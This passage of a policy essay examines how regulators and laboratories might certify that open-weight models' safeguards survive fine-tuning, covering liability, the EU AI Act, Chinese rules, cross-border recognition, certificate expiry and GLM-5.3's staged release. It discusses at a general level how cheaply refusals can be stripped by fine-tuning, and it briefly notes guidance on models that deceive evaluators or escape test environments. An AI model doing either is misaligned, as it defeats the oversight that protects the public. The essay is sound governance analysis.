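Companies and governments have adopted only parts of the proposal. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or published findings. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as not endangering public safety and following the company's disclosure policy, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. In the United States, the Copyright Office decided against a proposed exemption for AI safety research in October 2024. It concluded that the main obstacles were companies' terms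 and account controls, not the copyright rule against bypassing digital locks. As of early December 2026, no American law is known to give AI safety researchers general protection.

Protecting researchers is easier to justify than protecting certifiers, because researchers who publish safeguard failures make careless certificates easier to detect. The protection should end if someone uploads a dangerous copy of the model. A company's promise not to sue would also not protect researchers from criminal prosecution.

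### Protection without carelessness

The argument for protecting certifiers is that their fees are tiny compared with the harm a model could do. Suppose one certificate in 1,000 leads to a judgment of $1 billion. The expected cost per certificate is

$1,000,000,000 / 1,000 = $1 million

which is more than the whole estimated price of a test. Few laboratories would accept that risk, and insurers have little experience from which to calculate a premium. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

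The argument against complete immunity is that a certifier could save money by testing badly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which even trade groups whose members would buy audits wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. The Consumer Attorneys of California made a related argument about developers, writing that courts can already take good safety standards into account and that victims should not lose their rights when a certifier's standards are inadequate.

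A cap on damages is a possible compromise, but a low one has almost the same effect as immunity. Suppose an extra $300,000 of testing would cut the chance of a $1 billion judgment from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. With full liability, the extra testing saves the laboratory an expected $1 million and is worth doing. With a cap of $10 million, it saves only $10,000. The cap would have to be at least $300 million for the extra testing to pay for itself.

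Full liability would not solve this problem on its own, because the liability of a laboratory with $5 million in assets is, in practice, already capped at $5 million. Compulsory insurance would provide more money for victims, and insurers could charge careless laboratories more or refuse to cover them. The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. Insurance policies for certifiers would still need a coverage limit that insurers were willing to accept.

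German law caps an auditor's liability to a listed company at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no cap for gross negligence. A similar rule would suit fine-tuning tests. A laboratory that ran every listed attack but missed one setting that defeats the safeguards would have limited, insured liability, while one that skipped half the attacks would have no cap. Ordinary and gross negligence would be easier to tell apart if a standard defined what a competent test includes.

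A developer could instead post a bond before release, say $10 million held for two years. If anyone showed that a listed attack broke the safeguards within the certified budget, the developer would lose the money, whether or not a crime had occurred. Nobody would have to prove what a criminal did or what would have happened otherwise. Part of the money could reward the person who found the failure, and the rest could go into a fund for victims.

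Such a bond would discourage developers from seeking a certificate they did not believe in. But at 6% interest, tying up $10 million costs $600,000 a year, as much as a full test. A university could not afford that, and $10 million would cover only a small part of the damage from a successful biological attack. The bond also puts no pressure on the laboratory unless the laboratory must contribute some of the money.

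## Certificates across national borders

A fine, a bond or a damages award works only where a court can collect it, and an open-weight model soon spreads beyond the reach of any one country's courts. For example, a company in Hangzhou could train a large model and upload the weights to Hugging Face, an American platform, and to ModelScope, a Chinese one run by Alibaba. Volunteers could then share copies directly between their computers, and a German manufacturer could run the model on its servers.

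No authority along this route is known to require a certificate that the safeguards survive fine-tuning. The table shows what would probably happen if only one authority required it.

| Point on the route | Who could demand a certificate | Likely result if nobody else did |
|---|---|---|
| Developer in Hangzhou | Chinese government | An uncertified model would stay unpublished everywhere unless it leaked, but foreigners would have to trust a Chinese test |
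| Hugging Face | US government | Users would download the model from ModelScope |
| ModelScope | Chinese government | Users would download the model from Hugging Face |
| Peer-to-peer copies | Nobody, in practice | Copies would keep circulating |
| German manufacturer | European Commission | Most businesses would comply, but individuals could still download the model |

Only the Chinese government could reliably stop this release. The others could only make the published copies harder to get or riskier to use.

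### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based and even if the model is free. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The Act would therefore cover the Hangzhou company even if it had no European office.

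The Act's open-source exemption frees providers from some documentation duties and frees those based outside the EU from having to appoint an authorised representative there. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A provider of such a model based outside the EU must appoint a representative before placing the model on the market. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions, but does not test the model.

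Whether the exemption applies depends largely on computing. If the Hangzhou model uses 60 billion parameters for each token and the company trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the training took

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.44 × 10^25 operations

which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the same formula. An efficiently trained Chinese model can therefore be very capable and still escape the extra duties, unless the Commission adds it to the category.

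The developer could also exclude Europe in its licence. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models do not cover the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market counts as the model's provider. A German software firm could then have to give the Commission an evaluation of a model whose training data it has never seen.

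Someone who only removes the model's refusals would have no comparable obligations. Under the guidelines, a modifier counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The 300-million-token fine-tuning run described earlier would use 5.76 × 10^19 operations, about four millionths of the original computation.

The Act's maximum fine could badly hurt a small developer. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. But the Commission would struggle to collect the fine from a company with no assets in Europe, so the threat works best against developers who want European customers.

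The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and guidance on conducting external evaluations. Several Chinese companies received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), though Virkkunen did not name them. So the Commission is already using its powers on Chinese developers, but to request information rather than a certificate.

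### Rules and guidance in China

China's binding rules mainly concern services. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that the rules depend mainly on whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company that does may need a security assessment and a filing with regulators before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. The Hangzhou company would face these rules if it ran a public chatbot, but probably not if it only published weights.

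China's guidance goes further. TC260, the standards committee under the country's internet regulator, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and regulation. That version covered the spread of open-source models and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It says developers should validate safety during training, but Zhao notes that it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right of access.

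Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. That work could eventually lead to a certificate. The article also reports that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, but the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems.

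DeepSeek set its own conditions on 3 December 2026 in a policy covering hacking, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company compares each model with the frontier separately in each area. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that permission to offer a model online does not automatically allow DeepSeek to publish its weights. DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for download with its online service's filters switched off. This would test the model as users download it, but not after an attacker has retrained it.

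For a model at or beyond the frontier in a risk area, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless it has documented a margin of safety internally, which is still self-attestation. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, which describes this condition, also cites an October count by SemiAnalysis, in which only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results.

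### Accepting another country's tests

If China, the United States and the EU each demanded a full test at $600,000, the developer would pay $1.8 million. Under mutual recognition, each would accept results from the others' laboratories as its own, so the developer would need only one test.

Most ordinary testing laboratories rely on an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) created in 2000. Its signatories are accreditation bodies rather than governments. Before an accreditation body joins, assessors from existing signatories observe its work to check that it judges laboratories properly, and they return every few years. Signatories promote acceptance of one another's accredited results. In January 2026 ILAC merged with the International Accreditation Forum, its counterpart for certification bodies, to form Global Accreditation Cooperation. Chinese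 and American accreditation bodies both take part.

In principle, then, a German buyer could rely on an accredited Chinese laboratory. But no accreditation body is known to accredit laboratories to test safeguards against fine-tuning attacks. Governments can also still refuse results under the arrangement. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by companies or governments it considers a security threat. In September it began withdrawing recognition from several Chinese state-owned laboratories, although they had been accredited.

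Governments that sign the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement agree to accept security certificates for computer products from other member countries. More than 30 countries take part, including the United States but not China. Some issue certificates and the rest only accept them. Experts from existing issuers examine a new issuer's work before other members accept its certificates. Since 2014, automatic recognition has covered only certificates based on jointly written requirements or on the lowest levels of evaluation. A country may also refuse a certificate if the product will protect classified information.

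Governments limit recognition in this way because a foreign laboratory might overlook a weakness that its own government wants to exploit. No state would send a rival's laboratory the classified questions it uses to test biological or nuclear knowledge, either. Countries could share the public questions and each run the classified ones themselves.

Certifiers in different countries could accept each other's reported failures more readily than reported passes. If a Chinese laboratory broke a model's safeguards, it could send the attack settings to a European one, which could repeat that single run for perhaps a few hundred dollars. A reported pass would be much harder to verify. Accepting it without repeating the whole test would also lose the chance to catch a weakness the first laboratory missed. If three laboratories each miss 20% of breakable safeguards, and their misses are independent,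 all three will miss only 0.8% (0.2^3) of them.

Researchers can check a foreign laboratory's open-weight model without its permission, but only after the weights are released. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that this makes open-weight models unusually promising for cooperation, because researchers anywhere can check them against a standard instead of relying on blind trust. The EU's Joint Research Centre already evaluates Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not negotiated special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026).

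### Joint tests by the AI institutes

Institutes that test a model together can find out whether their results are comparable enough for each to recognise the others'. Nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched an international network of AI institutes in November 2024. For its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text.

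Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The safeguards' strength varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also compared the automatic grader's grades with human readers' grades and found that its reliability varied too. A difference between two countries' scores could therefore come from the model or the grading.

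In a third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. They focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores, because methods for testing agents were new.

None of these exercises is known to have included fine-tuning attacks. Before recognising one another's durability tests, the institutes would need to run a comparison like the one proposed earlier for three laboratories. Chinese laboratories would have to take part for their certificates to be recognised.

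### The talks between Washington and Beijing

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, that the aims included sharing best practices for testing advanced models.

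That aim comes closest to certification, because two countries that agreed on how to attack a model could begin to compare results. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of early December, no agreement on open weights is known. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before release.

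Joint rules look unlikely for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to play the main role. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led body that would review frontier models, open or closed, from any country, up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the reviews would be voluntary at first. To take part, a Chinese developer would have to send its unreleased weights to a body led by China's main rival, and Beijing might well forbid that.

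### Hosting platforms as a checkpoint

A platform could refuse to host any large model that lacks a certificate, whatever country the model came from. Checking would take little effort, because the platform would only compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one on the certificate. About 28 new open-weight families appear each year, so staff could also review each case by hand.

Modified copies are harder to handle, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. It would need its own certificate even if DeepSeek V3 had one. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model copies stripped of their refusals. A platform would achieve little by requiring a certificate for the original model while accepting such copies.

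Platforms would also need shared rules, or developers would upload to the most lenient platform. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on rules for disclosing risks, prohibiting certain uses and assigning security duties. The recommendation could give ModelScope a role, but it does not require a tampering test.

Mirrored copies make certification even harder to enforce. In a peer-to-peer network, anyone who downloads a file can pass it on, so there is no central server for an authority to shut down. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its first Llama model to approved researchers, someone shared the weights this way. The links usually contain a fingerprint of the file, so a careful user could confirm that a mirrored copy matched the certified one, but an attacker would not care whether it matched.

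Cloud companies can control the models they offer in their catalogues. Many businesses use these catalogues because a very large model needs dozens of expensive chips. The companies have much less control over models that customers load onto rented chips themselves.

### Whether one permissive country is enough

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting them. An attacker needs only one suitable model, so certification delays attackers by about as long as the best uncertified model lags behind the best certified ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a scheme without China might gain very little time.

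The opposing view is that developers would follow the strictest large market, as car makers often build every car to the toughest emission rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect. The effect is strongest when separate products for different markets are expensive to make. A developer would rather maintain one set of weights than two, so if German manufacturers or cloud companies insisted on certificates, it would have a reason to certify the version it publishes worldwide. But excluding a market in the licence, as Tencent has done, is cheaper than certifying, and anyone in that market can still download the file.

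Buyers do not seem to be insisting on certificates yet. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. LB.ua reports that a leading German technology company is dropping the French developer Mistral for Chinese models. Governments can change their own purchasing more directly. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that in October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, citing supply-chain and data-security risks. A certificate about fine-tuning would not have addressed those risks.

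The two views predict different behaviour once a large market demands certificates. If Bradford's argument holds, foreign developers would start testing and strengthening the weights they publish everywhere. If it doesn't, more of them would exclude the market in their licences or ignore the demand. Researchers could count these responses for every major open-weight release in the two years before and after the rule. They would also need to know which models criminals used. If criminals switched to uncertified models within weeks, Stoica's argument would hold for misuse even if every business bought certified models.

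DeepSeek's policy shows how hard it will be to identify the cause of a change. The policy came four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, which fits the Brussels effect, but it also came less than three months after China's TC260 published Framework 3.0. The Bulgarian article attributes the policy to changing attitudes within China.

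## What a certificate means when a release cannot be recalled

Even if every country demanded the same certificate, some certificates would turn out to be wrong. The product determines how much anyone can do about such a mistake.

If a car passes its safety checks and its brakes later prove faulty, American law requires the maker to notify registered owners and repair the cars for free. Some owners never bring their cars in, but the repaired ones are safe again. The American system depends on recalls because car makers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve them before sale. It tests some afterwards and can order a recall.

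A company that hosts a model has more control than a car maker, because it runs every copy its customers use. It can patch the model overnight or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. It can also act against individual users. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI would probably detect and ban an attacker on ChatGPT, but nobody can do so when the attacker runs an open model on their own computer.

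A developer cannot repair or withdraw weights it has published. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. By 6 September Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads, and Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Repeat and automated downloads inflate the count, but Z.ai could not take back any of the copies. A developer can publish a corrected version, but an attacker would keep the old one. Tse and colleagues note that such updates work only if others choose to adopt them.

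Withdrawing a certificate warns banks and other users to stop relying on the certificate, but leaves every released copy of the model as dangerous as before. Anyone who certifies a model for release is in effect predicting that its safeguards will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### How a certificate ages

According to Zloczower and colleagues, this forecast is difficult because the developer commits to a defence before release, and the attacker can then study the weights, decide how long to train, and wait for better methods.

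Suppose a laboratory certifies a safeguard against attacks costing up to $10,000, and the least costly attack that works today costs $20,000. If that cost falls threefold a year, then after t years it is

$20,000 / 3^t

This reaches $10,000 when 3^t = 2, so

t = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years

The certificate would be out of date after about seven and a half months. The threefold fall in the cost of attacks is only an assumption. H100 rental prices rose in 2026, so the fall would have to come from better methods rather than cheaper computing. The table shows how long a certificate would last with other rates and safety margins.

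| Cost of the cheapest working attack, compared with the certified limit | Cost halves each year | Cost falls threefold each year | Cost falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 25 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 80 months | 50 months | 24 months |

A laboratory learns the margin only if it keeps attacking beyond the certified limit. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from research on other attacks on machine learning, which is to double the number of attack steps and check that the attack doesn't become more successful. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The true margin may still be smaller than the measured one, because the laboratory may have missed a more efficient attack.

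The table also assumes that costs fall gradually, whereas a new discovery could cut the cost from $20,000 to $200 in a day. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken advanced unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone publishes a shortcut like this for a certified safeguard, the chance that the safeguard gets through a year without one is

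0.95^12 ≈ 0.54

A certificate that a model is harmless can also become outdated. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. In Z.ai's own tests, this raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. A June certificate that GLM-5.2 was only moderately good at hacking would have been a poor guide to what others could make from its weights by August. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training, but a hostile government might.

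### What an expiry date can do

A certifier could limit each certificate to six months. Companies that use the model would then know when to ask for a new test, and the developer would have to stop advertising the old result. Regular retests would also uncover some failures before criminals exploited them.

Downloaded copies of the weights would still work after the certificate expired. A developer that publishes weights based on a six-month certificate exposes the public to the model for as long as attackers find it useful, which could be years. An expiry date suits a company that can stop using the model, but someone deciding whether to release the weights needs a forecast of how well the safeguards will hold over that whole period.

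### Weighing release against waiting

A simple rule compares the expected harm from a false pass with the cost of delay. Release the weights now only if

p × H < B

Here p is the chance that the model has passed the test even though its safeguard will fail, H is the harm that would follow, and B is the benefit lost by waiting.

If p is 5%, H is $1 billion and a three-month wait would cost $30 million in lost benefits, the expected harm is

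0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

and the developer should wait. For a hosted model with the same test result, the answer changes. If the company would notice the failure and withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm had occurred, the expected harm would be only $5 million, and the company should release it.

Waiting is also valuable because a developer that holds a model back by mistake can still publish it in three months, but can't recall a model it published by mistake. Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today can become less risky as circumstances change, for instance because defenders have fixed the software it could attack.

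But the simple rule assumes that waiting removes the whole risk. If three more months of testing would catch only half of the false passes, waiting would prevent

0.025 × $1 billion = $25 million

of expected harm and cost $30 million, so the developer should release the model now. If the extra tests would catch four-fifths of the false passes, waiting would prevent $40 million of harm and be worthwhile. A delay in which nobody runs new tests or strengthens defences has only costs.

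Holding back a model can also hurt defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was among the open-weight models that helped Hugging Face investigate its July break-in. If Z.ai had held it back, the investigators would have needed another model. Thinking Machines favours releasing models in stages, but quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. A delay may hurt defenders more than attackers if criminals already have a comparable model.

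People also disagree about the size of H. After the launch of GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with open-weight models, warned that such models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that such warnings may overstate the threat, citing the joint American and British tests of Kimi K3. That model did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. However, GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than Kimi K3, scoring 54.4% against 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests.

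The argument about defenders is also much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but developing a vaccine takes far longer. If the harm could reach $100 billion and waiting still costs $30 million, the developer should release the model only if p is below

$30 million / $100 billion = 0.03%

A certifier could not show from its record that fewer than 0.03% of its certificates fail. To establish that with 95% confidence, it would need about 10,000 certificates without a failure, which would take more than 350 years at 28 model families a year. For harm on this scale, the case for release has to rest on evidence that the model would not be dangerous without its safeguard.

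### Staged release and GLM-5.3

A developer can partly make up for the lack of a recall by releasing a model in stages, because it can still patch or withdraw the model until it releases the weights. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, cite GLM-5.3 as their example, with access for vetted partners first, then wider access, then release of the weights.

News reports confirm that the weights came last but differ on who had access to the model at first. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios reported that day that only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. But 站长之家's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3，自称编程的开源模型* reported that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the model from the same day, as could users of several other coding platforms. Both reports could be right if Z.ai gave its partners hacking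 functions that it kept from ordinary subscribers.

On 19 August Z.ai opened its programming interface, which lets other companies build GLM-5.3 into their own software. It published the model's weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence allows anyone to fine-tune the model. Only organizations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service to others need a security review.

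Much less is known about the tests. According to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), Z.ai and more than ten security teams, including ones from Tsinghua University and Tencent, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects since the release of GLM-5.2. This work helped the software's owners, but it tested their code rather than the model's safeguards. Z.ai also says it spent the two weeks before 28 August on a comprehensive safety evaluation. It had promised to limit the model's usefulness for attacks while preserving its value to defenders. The model card gives scores for coding, general ability and hacking, but no results from the safety evaluation and no fine-tuning test. As of early December 2026, Z.ai is not known to have published either.

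The stages gave Z.ai two weeks to react to any misuse, but they probably revealed little about tampering. To learn more about tampering, Z.ai would have had to let some partners fine-tune the model before release, and no report mentions that it did.

A stage also needs a rule for stopping. 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代* reported on 19 August that the weights would follow on 28 August, so Z.ai had set the release date before finishing its evaluation. It could still have postponed the release, but it did not say publicly what result would have caused a delay. A stricter developer would publish the results it required at the start and set the date only after the model had achieved them.

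### After a certificate fails

Tse and colleagues accept that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, only "ecosystem-level responses" remain. A certification scheme should specify in advance who is responsible for each response.

After a successful attack, the certifier should publicly withdraw the certificate and name the exact model file, the score the attack reached and what the attack cost, without publishing instructions for it. Researchers often keep a flaw in a hosted model secret until the company has fixed it. For an open-weight model, that delay makes sense only if defenders can use the time.

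Hosting platforms can remove the file or attach a warning, but other copies will stay in circulation. Companies that run the model for customers can add filters or switch to another model.

Which defenders to warn depends on what the model can do. If it is good at hacking, the maintainers of widely used software need to look for flaws quickly. Z.ai already lets open-source maintainers scan their code with a GLM model. If the danger is biological, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders more strictly.

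The certifier should also try the successful attack on every other certified model that uses the same safeguard, and suspend those models' certificates until it has the results. Testing is cheap if the attack is a single fine-tuning run, which cost about $120 in the earlier example of a large model. Victims may be able to claim damages, but that doesn't make any copy safer.

Finally, each failure should influence the next release decision. If two of a certifier's first 20 certificates fail within a year, 10% is a better estimate of p than 5%, and the expected harm in the example doubles to $100 million. Developers and regulators can make this correction only if certifiers publish all their failures.

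### Wording for an accurate certificate

An accurate certificate for the safeguard in the ageing example could read:

> Between 1 October and 30 November 2026, we attacked the model file identified below 40 times, using six listed methods and spending up to $10,000 per attack, including computing, data and staff time. To pass, the model had to score no more than 0.30 on the named test after every attack. The highest score was 0.27. We broke the safeguard when we spent $20,000. We did not test other methods, modified copies of the model, or attackers who give the model scientific documents. This certificate does not mean that the model is safe. Someone with more money or a different method may be able to remove the safeguard. Attacks may become cheaper, and a new one could defeat the safeguard at any time. We will repeat the tests by 1 June 2027 and publish the results. If we withdraw this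 certificate, copies of the model will remain in use, and nobody can recall them.

The retest is due about six months after the tests, before a threefold yearly fall in attack costs would use up the margin. The certifier could also require the developer to use a fixed short statement in advertisements: "Withstood 40 attacks costing up to $10,000 each, as of November 2026. Failed at $20,000." A company would find it harder to present that statement as a general promise of safety. Anyone deciding whether to publish a dangerous model would also see that an attacker could remove the safeguard for about $20,000.
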